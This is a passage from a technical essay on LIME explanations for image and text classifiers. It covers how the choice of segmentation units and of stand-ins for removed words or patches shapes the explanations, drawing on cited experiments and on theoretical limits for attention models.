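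In the last row of the table, LIME used text boxes and a single unit for the rest of the page. It reached the highest $R^2$ in the study, but its insertion score was lower than its deletion score, which is worse than a random order would do. The huge background unit may account for much of the variation in the outputs, which would raise $R^2$ without helping to rank the text boxes.

Telnoff and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that units should follow the structure of the document. The 4 × 4 grid, which divides the page without regard to its content, had the best agreement between runs and beat both super-pixel methods on $R^2$ and insertion. Some of the grid's advantage comes from having only 16 units, because LIME needs fewer masks to estimate 16 weights than a hundred. When the text boxes were combined with grids, agreement fell from 0.843 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.615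 with a 30 × 10 one. The text boxes' lead on both insertion and deletion is better evidence that meaningful units help.

The experiment also includes an example of the harm that the objection predicts. Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that differ by category, and classifiers learn to rely on these codes instead of the document's content. According to earlier research that Telnoff and colleagues cite, this affects 25% to 50% of predictions. An explanation ought to expose such a shortcut, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers in 2016.

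Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as units, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC regions as units, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and on one page it was 71. The code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it, which spreads its effect over regions that look like background. The count favours text boxes somewhat, because the 15 pages were those on which text boxes had already put the code first. A fairer comparison would start from pages where covering the code is known to change the prediction.

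The damage done by badly chosen units isn't specific to attention, since a ResNet-50 has none. Other work cited in the study found that vision transformers also lose much of their accuracy on this benchmark when the codes are hidden. In a Vision Transformer, super-pixels with irregular borders also cut across the square patches, so switching one super-pixel on or off alters parts of many tokens.

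An older experiment found a similar spread with another ResNet-50. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained the network to detect malaria in images of blood cells and compared LIME's top region with the area a person had marked as relevant. On 85 correctly classified infected cells, the average overlap was 0.52 with LIME's default Quickshift settings, 0.89 with tuned settings, and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. These figures measure plausibility, and the network may have used something other than the parasite. The researchers also tuned the settings to maximise the overlap. Still, the way LIME segments the image can affect whether its explanation of the same model appears to match a human expert's judgement.

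### Words, phrases or sentences

For large language models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists parts of words, tokens, longer spans, sentences, whole documents, system prompts and retrieved passages as possible units, and describes the choice among them as one of the field's unsolved problems. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning can supply units too. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units, so a step in the model's reasoning can appear as a cause of its answer.

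Larger units are attractive for explaining models with attention. Suppose a model returns 0.8 for a review ending in "not bad", 0.1 if only "bad" remains, 0.4 if only "not" remains and 0.5 if both are gone. No sum of separate weights for the two words fits all four outputs. If "not bad" is a single unit, only the outputs 0.8 and 0.5 need explaining, and a weight of 0.3 fits them exactly. The surrogate no longer has to express the interaction between the two words, because both are inside the same unit.

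But part of the improvement comes from no longer testing "not" and "bad" separately, so the surrogate doesn't have to fit the interaction between them. If the whole review were one unit, a weighted sum would fit any model perfectly but wouldn't show which words mattered. A higher $R^2$ with larger units is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation, and we need a test that doesn't depend on the surrogate's fit.

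*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of models that judged whether a passage contained the answer to a question. A good explanation should pick out the sentence that contains the answer. The paper's method, which uses sentences as units, scored 88.6 out of 100 for overlap with the right sentence, using 10 altered copies of each passage. LIME, with its word weights added up by sentence, scored 37.7 with 10 copies and 58.0 with 100.

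LIME was at a severe disadvantage here. The passages averaged 138 words, and 10 or even 100 copies are too few to estimate 138 weights properly, whereas the five sentences of a typical passage allow only about 34 combinations. Rychener and colleagues report that their method also beat LIME with 1,000 copies on a smaller sample, but the LIME package's default is 5,000. The task was also to identify a sentence, which suits their method because it works in sentences.

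They also found that deleting sentences changes BERT's vectors less than deleting words, a result that doesn't depend on the number of copies. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, deleted either one sentence or the same number of random words from each, and compared BERT's vectors for the altered and original texts. The measured distance between the two sets of vectors was 8.6 after deleting words and 4.1 after deleting sentences. A passage with a sentence missing still resembles ordinary text, so the model's answer to it is easier to trust.

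*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compares two ways to score the words in a recording. One alters whole words at a time, and the other scores much finer slices of the input and then combines the scores. Altering whole words was much more reliable for tasks that depend on particular words. It seems better to alter the units that the reader will see than to alter smaller ones and add up the results, because the effect of altering a group equals the sum of its members' effects only if they don't interact.

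LIME itself does respectably with sentences as its units. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked two fairly small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write biographies from lists of one-fact sentences. Each explanation method had to identify the facts behind a given sentence of the biography. The researchers then prompted the model once with only the chosen facts and once with only the others, and measured how much better the text from the chosen facts supported the original sentence.

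LIME's gap was 0.131 for Llama and 0.250 for Gemma, slightly ahead of the 0.108 and 0.228 that the researchers' own new method achieved. Choosing facts at random gave negative gaps. Both models are transformers with dozens of attention layers, yet a weighted sum over sentences still identified much of what mattered. However, the task favored LIME because each sentence held one separate fact, and such facts interact less than the sentences of an argument do.

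LIME still takes a lot of computation when its units are sentences. The prompts in that study averaged about 15 sentences, and 15 sentences can be masked in 32,768 ways. The researchers capped LIME at 1,000 queries per prompt, and each query required the model to generate a new text.

Sentences are not the best choice for every method. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of an AI agent's actions through long conversations, compares them with words. Averaging attention weights worked better with sentences, because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and function words, and a longer unit dilutes those spikes. A method that repeatedly samples parts of the conversation gave finer control with words, but became too slow to use at scale. Rychener and colleagues suggest using words for short texts such as tweets and paragraphs for very long ones. They also give a reason to prefer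 sentences that is unrelated to fidelity. In one film review, LIME highlighted the word "worst", while the sentence-level explanation made clear that the reviewer meant the worst villain and not the worst screenplay.

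## What the model sees when a word or image patch is removed

A 0 in LIME's on/off list means a unit is absent, but most networks have no input that represents absence. An image network needs a colour for every pixel, and a text network treats the remaining words as the whole text. Whoever runs LIME therefore has to decide what goes in the gap. Researchers call the absence of part of an input "missingness" and a stand-in for it, such as a black patch, a "missingness approximation". The choice of stand-in is part of the function $F$ that the surrogate imitates, so a different choice can change the explanation even though the network stays the same.

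| Removal method | What the network receives | Similar inputs in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word | A shorter and often ungrammatical text | Short texts, yes; broken ones, seldom |
| Unknown-word token | The token BERT uses for text outside its vocabulary | Seldom, because word pieces cover nearly all words |
| Mask token | The token that hid words while BERT learned to guess them | Yes in that first stage, but usually not when BERT later learned to classify |
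| Mean-colour patch | A flat patch in the average colour of the pixels it covers | Flat areas such as sky, yes; a picture made of flat patches, no |
| Black patch | A picture with black holes in it | Seldom |
| Generated filler | A complete text or picture with new content in the gap | Yes, if the filler is good |

A language model's mask token is unrelated to LIME's masks, and GPT-2 doesn't have one. When the LIME package replaces a word with its made-up placeholder, which isn't in BERT's vocabulary, the tokenizer splits the placeholder into pieces, so the network receives a few meaningless tokens instead of one word.

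Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. Training never corrected the network's outputs on them, so those outputs may have little to do with the evidence left in the input. This is a serious problem for LIME because almost all its data come from altered copies of the input. For images, the LIME package switches off each super-pixel with a probability of one half, so a typical copy has about half its regions covered.

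Suppose a photo of a dog has ten super-pixels, and the network switches from "dog" to "crossword puzzle" as LIME blacks out more of them. If the probability of "dog" depends only on how many are black, the best surrogate fitted to all possible masks gives all ten the same weight, which measures how the network reacts to black patches and not which parts of the dog it uses. With a random sample of masks, the weights differ slightly by chance, and LIME ranks the super-pixels by those differences.

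### Mean colour or black

In the 2016 paper, LIME painted missing super-pixels grey, but the released package by default fills each one with its own mean colour. Sokol and Flach show that the choice of colour can greatly change the prediction. In their example, a network classifies a photo as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. When they filled all segments but one with their own mean colours, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%.

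Filling each segment with its mean colour preserves much of the picture. Segments usually follow the edges of objects, so the result looks something like a blurred photo in which the dog's outline is still visible. If the probability stayed between 77% and 83% for all the masks, LIME would give every segment a tiny weight, even though the network was using the dog's shape.

Sokol and Flach tested eight ways of colouring the removed segments in 100 ImageNet photos with Inception v3, a convolutional network. They used six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and the mean colour. As they covered more segments, the mean colour changed the network's top probability less than any other option, and the difference grew when they divided the photos into more, smaller segments. The other seven options had similar effects. Sokol and Flach conclude that people should avoid the mean colour.

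Their test treats a bigger change in probability as better removal, but a bigger change could also come from the network's reaction to strange black or pink shapes. The 9% in the dog example may therefore reflect both that reaction and the loss of the dog. The experiment shows that mean colours remove too little, but not whether black removes the right amount.

For some photos, no simple replacement colour works. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight colour rules on a photo of a band-aid, including black, the mean colour of neighbouring regions and the median colour along the image border. LIME never ranked the band-aid first. They explain that a colour can fail because it resembles the original, or because the outline of the covered region still reveals what was there.

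### Black patches and dropped patches

A transformer also allows the patch to be left out altogether. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of removal in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, using a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer (ViT-S) of similar size, with 26 million and 22 million parameters. Both models had learned to classify ImageNet photos, and the tests used 10,000 photos that were not in the training data.

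For the ResNet, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches 16 pixels wide. For the transformer, they turned every patch into a token with its position vector, then dropped the tokens of the missing patches before the attention layers. Attention can handle this because it averages over however many tokens it receives, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid for its filters. The remaining patches keep their original position vectors, but deleting a word from a text shifts the later words to earlier positions in BERT's input.

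When black patches covered half of each photo, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its prediction often changed even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the photo was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class, as measured by a standard dictionary of word relationships. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

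The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes. As patches were removed, it kept its original prediction for much longer than the ResNet did, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class. For a photo of a flatworm, for example, the transformer sometimes switched to "sea slug", while the ResNet's predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on both networks, with 1,000 altered copies per photo. They repeated the ResNet's explanations with eight baseline colours, setting the red, green and blue values each to zero or full. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the patches LIME ranked highest. The overlap was barely greater than for random rankings. The choice of colour can therefore determine which patches LIME picks out, even though Sokol and Flach found that different fixed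 colours lower the probability by similar amounts.

The transformer's explanations had to agree perfectly because tokens were removed rather than covered, so the choice of colour could have no effect.

The second test of the explanations is more informative. Jain and colleagues removed each photo's top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed, which is a form of deletion test that they call the top-K ablation test. They compared four rankings for each network:

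- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a copy of the network trained from a different random start
- LIME's ranking for the other architecture
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate, so LIME's explanations were hard to tell from random ones. On the transformer, LIME's ranking changed predictions fastest, followed by the ranking from the transformer's twin. The ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

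The ResNet result may mean that LIME's ranking is poor. But the test itself uses black patches, and if covering any patches confuses the network, the test may be unable to show that a ranking is decent. The disagreement across colours is evidence that the ranking is poor, but both problems were probably present.

### How much of the benefit comes from attention

In this case, a transformer's attention layers improved LIME's explanations, which is direct evidence that attention doesn't always make a model harder for LIME to explain. Although a transformer's words or patches may interact strongly, LIME can remove some of them without damaging the input.

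However, the main comparison changed both the architecture and the removal method. An extra experiment separated the two by blacking out patches for the transformer too. The transformer's predictions were still much less distorted than the ResNet's, though more distorted than when tokens were dropped. So some of the advantage comes from the transformer itself, even under ordinary LIME conditions. The experiment measured the network's predictions, so it doesn't establish how much LIME's rankings would have improved.

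Training can give a convolutional network the same advantage. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches missing at random, its predictions became much more stable, and its own LIME explanation beat the other three in the ablation test. Retraining the transformer the same way changed little. LIME seems to require a network whose predictions stay stable when parts of the input are missing, and using attention is one way to get that stability.

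Dropping tokens also weakens LIME's claim to be model-agnostic, because it requires changing how the network processes its input. Someone who can only send pictures and read probabilities cannot do that. The version of LIME that produced the best explanations in the study was therefore no longer purely black-box.

### Later work on missingness bias

Removing image patches can also bias a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a Vision Transformer that correctly detects a tumor in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, its prediction changed to "healthy" although the tumor was still visible. The skew toward "healthy" persisted when they avoided covering the central patches, where a tumor is most likely to be.

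Their measure of the bias compares how often the network predicts each class before and after the removal:

$$D = \sum_{c} p'_c \ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the network assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the same share for altered inputs. The measure is zero if the shares don't change. The results below are for a Vision Transformer larger than ViT-S, tested on chest X-rays.

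| Treatment | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.170 |
| Patches in the dataset's mean colour | 0.097 |
| Hiding missing patches from attention | 0.150 |
| Retraining with missing patches | 0.027 |
| Correcting the outputs | 0.009 |

Hiding the patches from attention barely helped here, although essentially the same method had worked very well on ImageNet. This limits how far the 2022 result generalizes. Sridhar and colleagues note that medical images vary less than ImageNet photos, but say that nobody knows how the bias depends on the architecture and the variety of the data.

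Part of the difference may come from the measure. Suppose 50 of 100 scans show a tumor, and the missing patches hide it completely in 20 of them. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would then report only 30 tumors, and the measure would be about 0.08. This can happen in medical images because the evidence is often small enough for missing patches to hide. The brain scan with the visible tumor is better evidence of a real bias, because nothing relevant was missing.

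The last row of the table is the paper's own remedy, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its class scores just before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The adjustment multiplies the scores by a small matrix and adds a constant to each, so for two classes it has only six numbers. Sridhar and colleagues choose these numbers so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the network's prediction for the intact one as often as possible.

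This simple correction can improve an explanation. Suppose the score for "tumor" minus the score for "healthy" is −6 on a half-covered scan with the tumor visible, and −8 when the tumor is covered too. The softmax turns these differences into "tumor" probabilities of 0.0025 and 0.0003, which leaves LIME almost nothing to fit. The network does respond to the tumor, but the black patches have pushed its probabilities so close to zero that the response hardly shows. Adding 7 to both differences gives 1 and −1, or probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which makes the effect of covering the tumor clear.

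On the brain scans, LIME's top-ranked patches preserved more of the network's confidence after the correction than before. Some of this gain would appear with any ranking, since the correction is designed to preserve predictions when patches are missing. But the correction needs only the network's scores, so people who can't retrain the network or drop its tokens can use it. It won't work for a service that returns only a label.

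Sridhar and colleagues also warn that someone could build a model to behave differently on altered inputs, so that explanations based on those inputs hide what the model normally relies on.

Lindl and colleagues replaced LIME's coloured patches with the output of an inpainting network, which fills each gap with a plausible continuation of the surrounding picture. With this filler, LIME finally ranked the band-aid first. On a standard measure of the distance between real and altered pictures, where lower is more realistic, inpainting scored 6.7 and mean colours scored 30.5.

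A good inpainting network can restore the content it is meant to replace. When Lindl and colleagues removed a region containing three rose hips, a few pixels around the edges remained, and the network reconstructed the rose hips from them. After they widened the removed area by eight pixels, the rose hips no longer appeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

Across 100 photos, the new explanations scored slightly better than LIME's on a test of whether a small crop around the highlighted region is enough for the network to recognize the object. But they took about 12 seconds each instead of 4, and were slightly less consistent from run to run. Lindl and colleagues suspect they were less consistent because the filler in one region depends on which other regions are missing. If an object covers two regions, for instance, the inpainting network may restore it from either half,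 so it disappears only when both are gone. The surrogate then has to fit an interaction that the filler created. The explained network, Inception v3, has no attention layers, so a poor fit with generated filler is not necessarily caused by attention.

### Missing words

Deleting a word is easier than deleting part of a picture, but the resulting input may still be unlike the network's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that LIME accurately describes how a trained model responds to such inputs. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

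If a BERT model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, LIME could explain its answer for "awful" by replacing the word with the mask token and comparing the two outputs. But the mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the second output depends largely on chance factors such as the random numbers the training started from. Two models that had learned the same thing about "awful" could therefore get different explanations.

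Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. The two best methods were replacing the tokens with the mask token and preventing attention from using them. Deletion, LIME's default for text, was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method with RoBERTa on film reviews. Replacing the tokens' embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse with BERT. A user can get part of this improvement without access to the network's internals by making LIME insert the mask token instead of its made-up placeholder word.

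The worst method averaged the model's predictions over words that another language model had generated for the gaps. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. This isn't strong evidence against fluent filler, because accuracy is a poor guide here to how familiar the text is to the model. If the filler turns "a dull film" into "a lovely film", the text is natural and the model is right to change its answer, but the test counts the change as an error.

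As with the ResNet, training on altered inputs nearly eliminated the differences. Hase and colleagues gave the model a second copy of each training text with at least half the tokens removed. This raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. Because this training produces a different model, it only helps people who can plan for explanations before they train.

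### Fluent filler and what it changes

For each mask, *LIME-LLM* keeps the words marked 1 unchanged and uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write new words in the other places. An earlier method, LLiMe, uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text, which can change many things at once. LLiMe also failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the toxic posts in the comparison, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

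The study explained the predictions of BERT classifiers for 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateXplain contains posts labelled for hate speech and offensive language, and CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a word people marked as important ranks above one they didn't. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

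| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's scores are 34%, 87% and 135% higher than LIME's. But these scores measure plausibility, or how well an explanation matches the words people marked. In the newsgroup example from 2016, LIME correctly showed that a classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host". Nobody would have marked those words as evidence of atheism, so that explanation would have scored badly. The researchers also tuned LIME-LLM's instructions on examples with marked words, while they ran LIME with its default settings.

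Two of LIME's scores are suspiciously low. If broken text gave LIME no useful information, it should score about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means it usually ranked the marked words below the others, and reversing its ranking would score 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. One possible cause is a reversed sign. The LIME package explains class 1 unless the user chooses another, and in CoLA that class is "acceptable", while all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. If the study used this default, that would also explain the score near 0.5 on SST-2, where half the reviews were positive and half were negative. Whatever the cause, the 135% gain is weak evidence that fluent filler works better than deletion.

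Another objection is that filler tests the effect of putting another word in the original's place rather than the effect of removing the original. This objection applies particularly to LIME-LLM because of how it chooses the replacement words. For half of its 20 altered copies, it prompts the language model to keep the predicted label. For the other half, it prompts the model to push the prediction toward a different label and forbids synonyms for important words.

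Suppose a classifier gives "a terrible film" a 0.05 probability of being positive. Deleting "terrible" raises this to 0.40, replacing it with "great" raises it to 0.95, and replacing it with "awful" leaves it at 0.05. The effect of "terrible" is then −0.35, −0.90 or zero, depending on the replacement. Each value is correct for its own comparison, and LIME-LLM's instructions determine how the explanation combines them. The explanation also depends on which words the language model treats as important, because it preferentially replaces those words in the copies meant to change the label. *Double Trouble* (2021) is an early criticism of using replacement words from models trained to predict hidden words, such as BERT.

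The objection doesn't show that deletion is better, because deletion also compares the original with a different text. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves the opposite claim, and deleting a word from a CoLA sentence can introduce a new grammatical error. In such cases, a fluent replacement may be the better comparison, provided the reader knows what the replacements were.

LIME-LLM's results also can't show whether broken text is why weighted sums fit transformers poorly, because they measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the model. Even a high $R^2$ would mean little with so few altered copies. For a sentence of 25 different words, the surrogate has 26 parameters, so an unpenalized fit to 20 copies could usually match every output exactly.

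Removing whole sentences avoids much of the damage to syntax that Rezaee and colleagues attribute to removing single tokens. It also requires no invented content, but a later sentence may still refer to something that was removed.

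## What LIME's weights measure

Most of the altered copies that LIME makes of a text are missing many words at once. A word's weight is therefore closer to its average effect on the output across those copies than to the effect of deleting only that word from the original text.

### How local the neighbourhood is

LIME removes a random number of a text's $d$ distinct words from each copy, with every number from 1 to $d$ equally likely. The average is $(d+1)/2$, just over half. If a review has 40 distinct words, about 125 of the default 5,000 copies are missing exactly one word, and about 125 have no words left.

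Each word remains in about half the copies. Any two words remain together in about a third of them, more than the quarter that independent coin flips would produce, because some masks remove very few words and others remove nearly all of them. So when one word is present, any other word is present about two-thirds of the time.

The kernel described earlier then lowers the weight of the emptier copies. In Mardaoui and Garreau's notation, where $t$ is the share of distinct words removed, it is

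$$\pi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the kernel width, which equals the earlier $\sigma$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The software multiplies distances by 100, so its default setting of 25 means $\nu = 0.25$.

| Share of words removed | Weight at $\nu = 0.1$ | Weight at $\nu = 0.25$ (default) | Weight at $\nu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
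| 25% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 75% | under 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 100% | under 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |

At the default width, a copy with half its words missing still counts half as much as the original. For a long text, the weighted average share of distinct words missing from a copy is about 30%, or 12 words out of 40, which is enough to turn most reviews into fragments. The copies are "local" in that they contain only words from the original text, but they need not closely resemble it.

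*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists locality as one of the method's five main problems. If the perturbed copies of the input don't represent the model's behaviour near that input, the explanation may not be specific to it.

A narrower kernel gives copies close to the original a larger share of the weight, but it lowers the total weight. At $\nu = 0.1$, the copies lack a weighted average of about 14% of the original's words, and the weights of 5,000 copies add up to about 1,150, compared with 2,500 at the default width.

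Changing the width can also reverse an explanation. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, also says that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations. Each explanation may be correct for its own neighbourhood.

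Other defaults vary between tools. DIANNA's *lime_text*, which wraps the official LIME code, keeps the width of 25 and the 5,000 copies but masks each occurrence of a word separately. The LIME package does this only when the user requests it.

### What the weights tend to with many copies

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME's weights would be without the randomness. As the number of copies grows, the weights settle on fixed values. If the kernel is also wide, so that all copies count about equally, and the text has many distinct words, the weight of word $j$ is approximately

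$$w_j \approx 3\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ kept}] - \frac{3}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ kept}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over LIME's random copies. The weight therefore depends on how much higher the average output is for heavily masked texts that keep this word than for those that keep a typical word.

The formula comes from ordinary least squares. The solution multiplies the inverse of a matrix by a list of the average outputs with each word present. The matrix records how often each word, and each pair of words, remains in the sampled texts. LIME's sampling treats all words alike, so for a wide kernel and a long text the matrix contains only three different numbers, close to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and can be inverted by hand.

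To see where the 3 comes from, suppose the model returns 1 if "food" is present and 0 otherwise. When "food" is kept, the average output is 1. When some other word is kept, "food" is present two-thirds of the time, so the average is 2/3. The difference is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives "food" its correct weight of 1.

The earlier "not bad" example shows how the formula handles words that interact. The model outputs 0.8 with both words, 0.1 with "bad" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone and 0.5 with neither. Suppose these words are in a long review and nothing else in it matters. The average output is 0.667 when "not" is kept and 0.567 when "bad" is kept, the same as when any irrelevant word is kept. The formula therefore gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of zero.

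But "bad" raises the output by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is missing, and the two effects cancel out. A narrower kernel counts copies containing "not" more heavily, so LIME's weight for "bad" rises to about 0.11 at the default width and 0.24 at a width of 0.1. Deleting only "bad" from the full review lowers the output by 0.4, which is more than any of these weights.

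Mardaoui and Garreau also tested whether LIME gives sensible explanations for models simple enough to check. One was a linear model that multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds up the results. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. If no single word dominates the text, LIME's weight for each word is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution.

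The factor differs from 1 because the software rescales each text's TF-IDF values so that their squares sum to one. When LIME removes some words, the values of the remaining words rise, much as attention weights do when tokens are removed. The factor is about the same for every word, so the ranking is still correct.

Mardaoui and Garreau also studied small decision trees, including one that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". They prove that LIME gives clearly positive weights to the words such a tree uses and weights near zero to the others. For a long text and a wide kernel, their results imply weights of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 each for "about" and "everything".

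However, if a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them doesn't change the tree's output, because either "food" or the pair "about" and "everything" is enough. A method that removed one word at a time would give all three a weight of zero. LIME identifies the right words because it removes many at once, which is an advantage of heavy masking. But it would be wrong to read the 0.7 as the effect of deleting "food" from the review.

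The number of copies the theorem requires grows like $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$, and at the default width the exponential alone is more than $10^{69}$. In practice, 5,000 copies were enough for the formulas to match LIME's output closely on reviews with 29 to 52 distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau couldn't prove that a word the model ignores always gets a weight of exactly zero, although LIME does have this guarantee on tables of numbers.

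### One layer of attention

Lopardo and colleagues applied the limit formula to the one-layer classifier with $H$ heads from the first section. They treat a removed word as a placeholder token in the same position.

LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so it is enough to study one head. Write $g_t$ for the exponential of token $t$'s score, the quantity that the softmax divides by the total. The head's output is then

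$$\frac{\sum_t g_t v_t}{\sum_u g_u}$$

Masking a word replaces its $g_t v_t$ in the numerator and its $g_t$ in the denominator with the placeholder's values. In a long input, the denominator sums so many terms that it stays close to its average for a given number of removed words. Lopardo and colleagues can therefore approximate the average of the fraction, which is hard to calculate, by dividing the average numerator by the average denominator.

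They then put these averages into the limit formula. For every word other than $j$, the two parts of the formula nearly cancel. What remains for word $j$, at position $t$, is

$$w_j \approx \frac{3}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} W^{(h)}\left(\alpha_t^{(h)} v_t^{(h)} - \tilde{\alpha}_t^{(h)} \tilde{v}_t^{(h)}\right)$$

The tildes mark the placeholder's attention weight and value vector at that position. In words, LIME takes what the word contributes to the output through each head, subtracts what the placeholder would contribute, and averages over the heads.

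The published factor of 3/2 looks 50% too large. The proof treats every number of removed words as equally likely even when a particular word is known to have stayed, but a word is more likely to stay when LIME removes few others. With the correct probabilities, which Mardaoui and Garreau give, the factor is 1. This doesn't affect the signs or ranking of the weights, because the factor is the same for every word.

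#### What LIME can show that attention weights can't

Attention weights are always positive, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. LIME's weight also depends on the value vector and the output row $W^{(h)}$, which together can make the weight negative.

Suppose a review contains "popular" and "questionable", and a single head gives them attention weights of 0.30 and 0.20. If the output row turns their value vectors into 0 and −2, their contributions are 0 and −0.40. If the placeholder would contribute 0.01 in either position, the differences between each word's contribution and the placeholder's are −0.01 and −0.41. LIME therefore gives "popular" almost no weight, even though the head attends to it most.

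Lopardo and colleagues show a similar case with a real review. Averaging the attention weights over the heads and taking their maximum both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but LIME and the four gradient-based methods they tried did not. All the methods gave "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and one gradient-based method showed that it counted against a positive prediction.

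Raw attention weights are a weak baseline, though. Someone with access to the network could get a signed contribution for each word by calculating $W^{(h)} \alpha_t^{(h)} v_t^{(h)}$, without running LIME. LIME's advantage is that it recovers nearly the same information from the outputs alone, as a model-agnostic method should.

Because of this subtraction, the weights also depend on the placeholder. If a word contributes about as much as the placeholder would, LIME gives it a weight near zero, even if both contributions are large. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the placeholder's embedding carefully.

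#### How far the result reaches

The theorem covers a case where attention is unusually easy for LIME. The classifier always has 256 positions, and those after the end of the review hold padding tokens, which also receive attention but which LIME never changes. The theorem assumes that the review takes up only a small part of a very long input, so the padding supplies most of the softmax's denominator, which hardly changes however many words LIME masks.

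Words in this model interact only through that denominator. If it stays nearly constant, the classifier is close to additive on the masked copies of one review, even though Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer can't be additive over all texts. Transformer software normally hides padding from attention, so the denominator includes only the text's own tokens and the special tokens, and masking half the words can change it a lot.

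Lopardo and colleagues tested the formula against real LIME runs on a test set of 25,000 film reviews. For each review, they measured the distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between LIME's weights and the formula's. The average distance was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. For a review with 71 distinct words, that average is a typical error of about 0.1 per word.

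It's hard to tell whether that is small, because they don't report how large the weights usually are. An error of 0.1 would hardly matter for weights around 2, but it would be twice the size of weights around 0.05. The good match mentioned earlier is more reassuring, but it covers only one review.

The approximation can also fail when words repeat. If a text consisted of two words repeated many times, removing every occurrence of one would change a large part of the denominator. Lopardo and colleagues expect the formula to hold with a few repetitions, and the test reviews contained repeated words. Masking each occurrence separately, as DIANNA does by default, avoids the problem.

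The restriction to one layer is harder to remove. The analysis could easily include adding each position's old vector back after attention, because that step is linear. But the feed-forward networks in a real transformer are not linear, and every further layer calculates its attention weights from vectors that the masking has already changed. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer.

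Their appendix includes a small experiment with a deeper classifier, which has six layers of six heads each and classified 82.22% of film reviews correctly. They had no formula for this model, so they compared LIME's weights for one review with the average attention weights in the first layer. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of LIME's weights.

They attribute the negative correlation to the review being negative, and conclude that LIME and attention are related in deeper models too. This is weak evidence about LIME because it comes from one review. A correlation with first-layer attention also would not show that LIME's weights are right, since attention weights can mislead for reasons given in the one-layer analysis.

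### Why repeated runs differ

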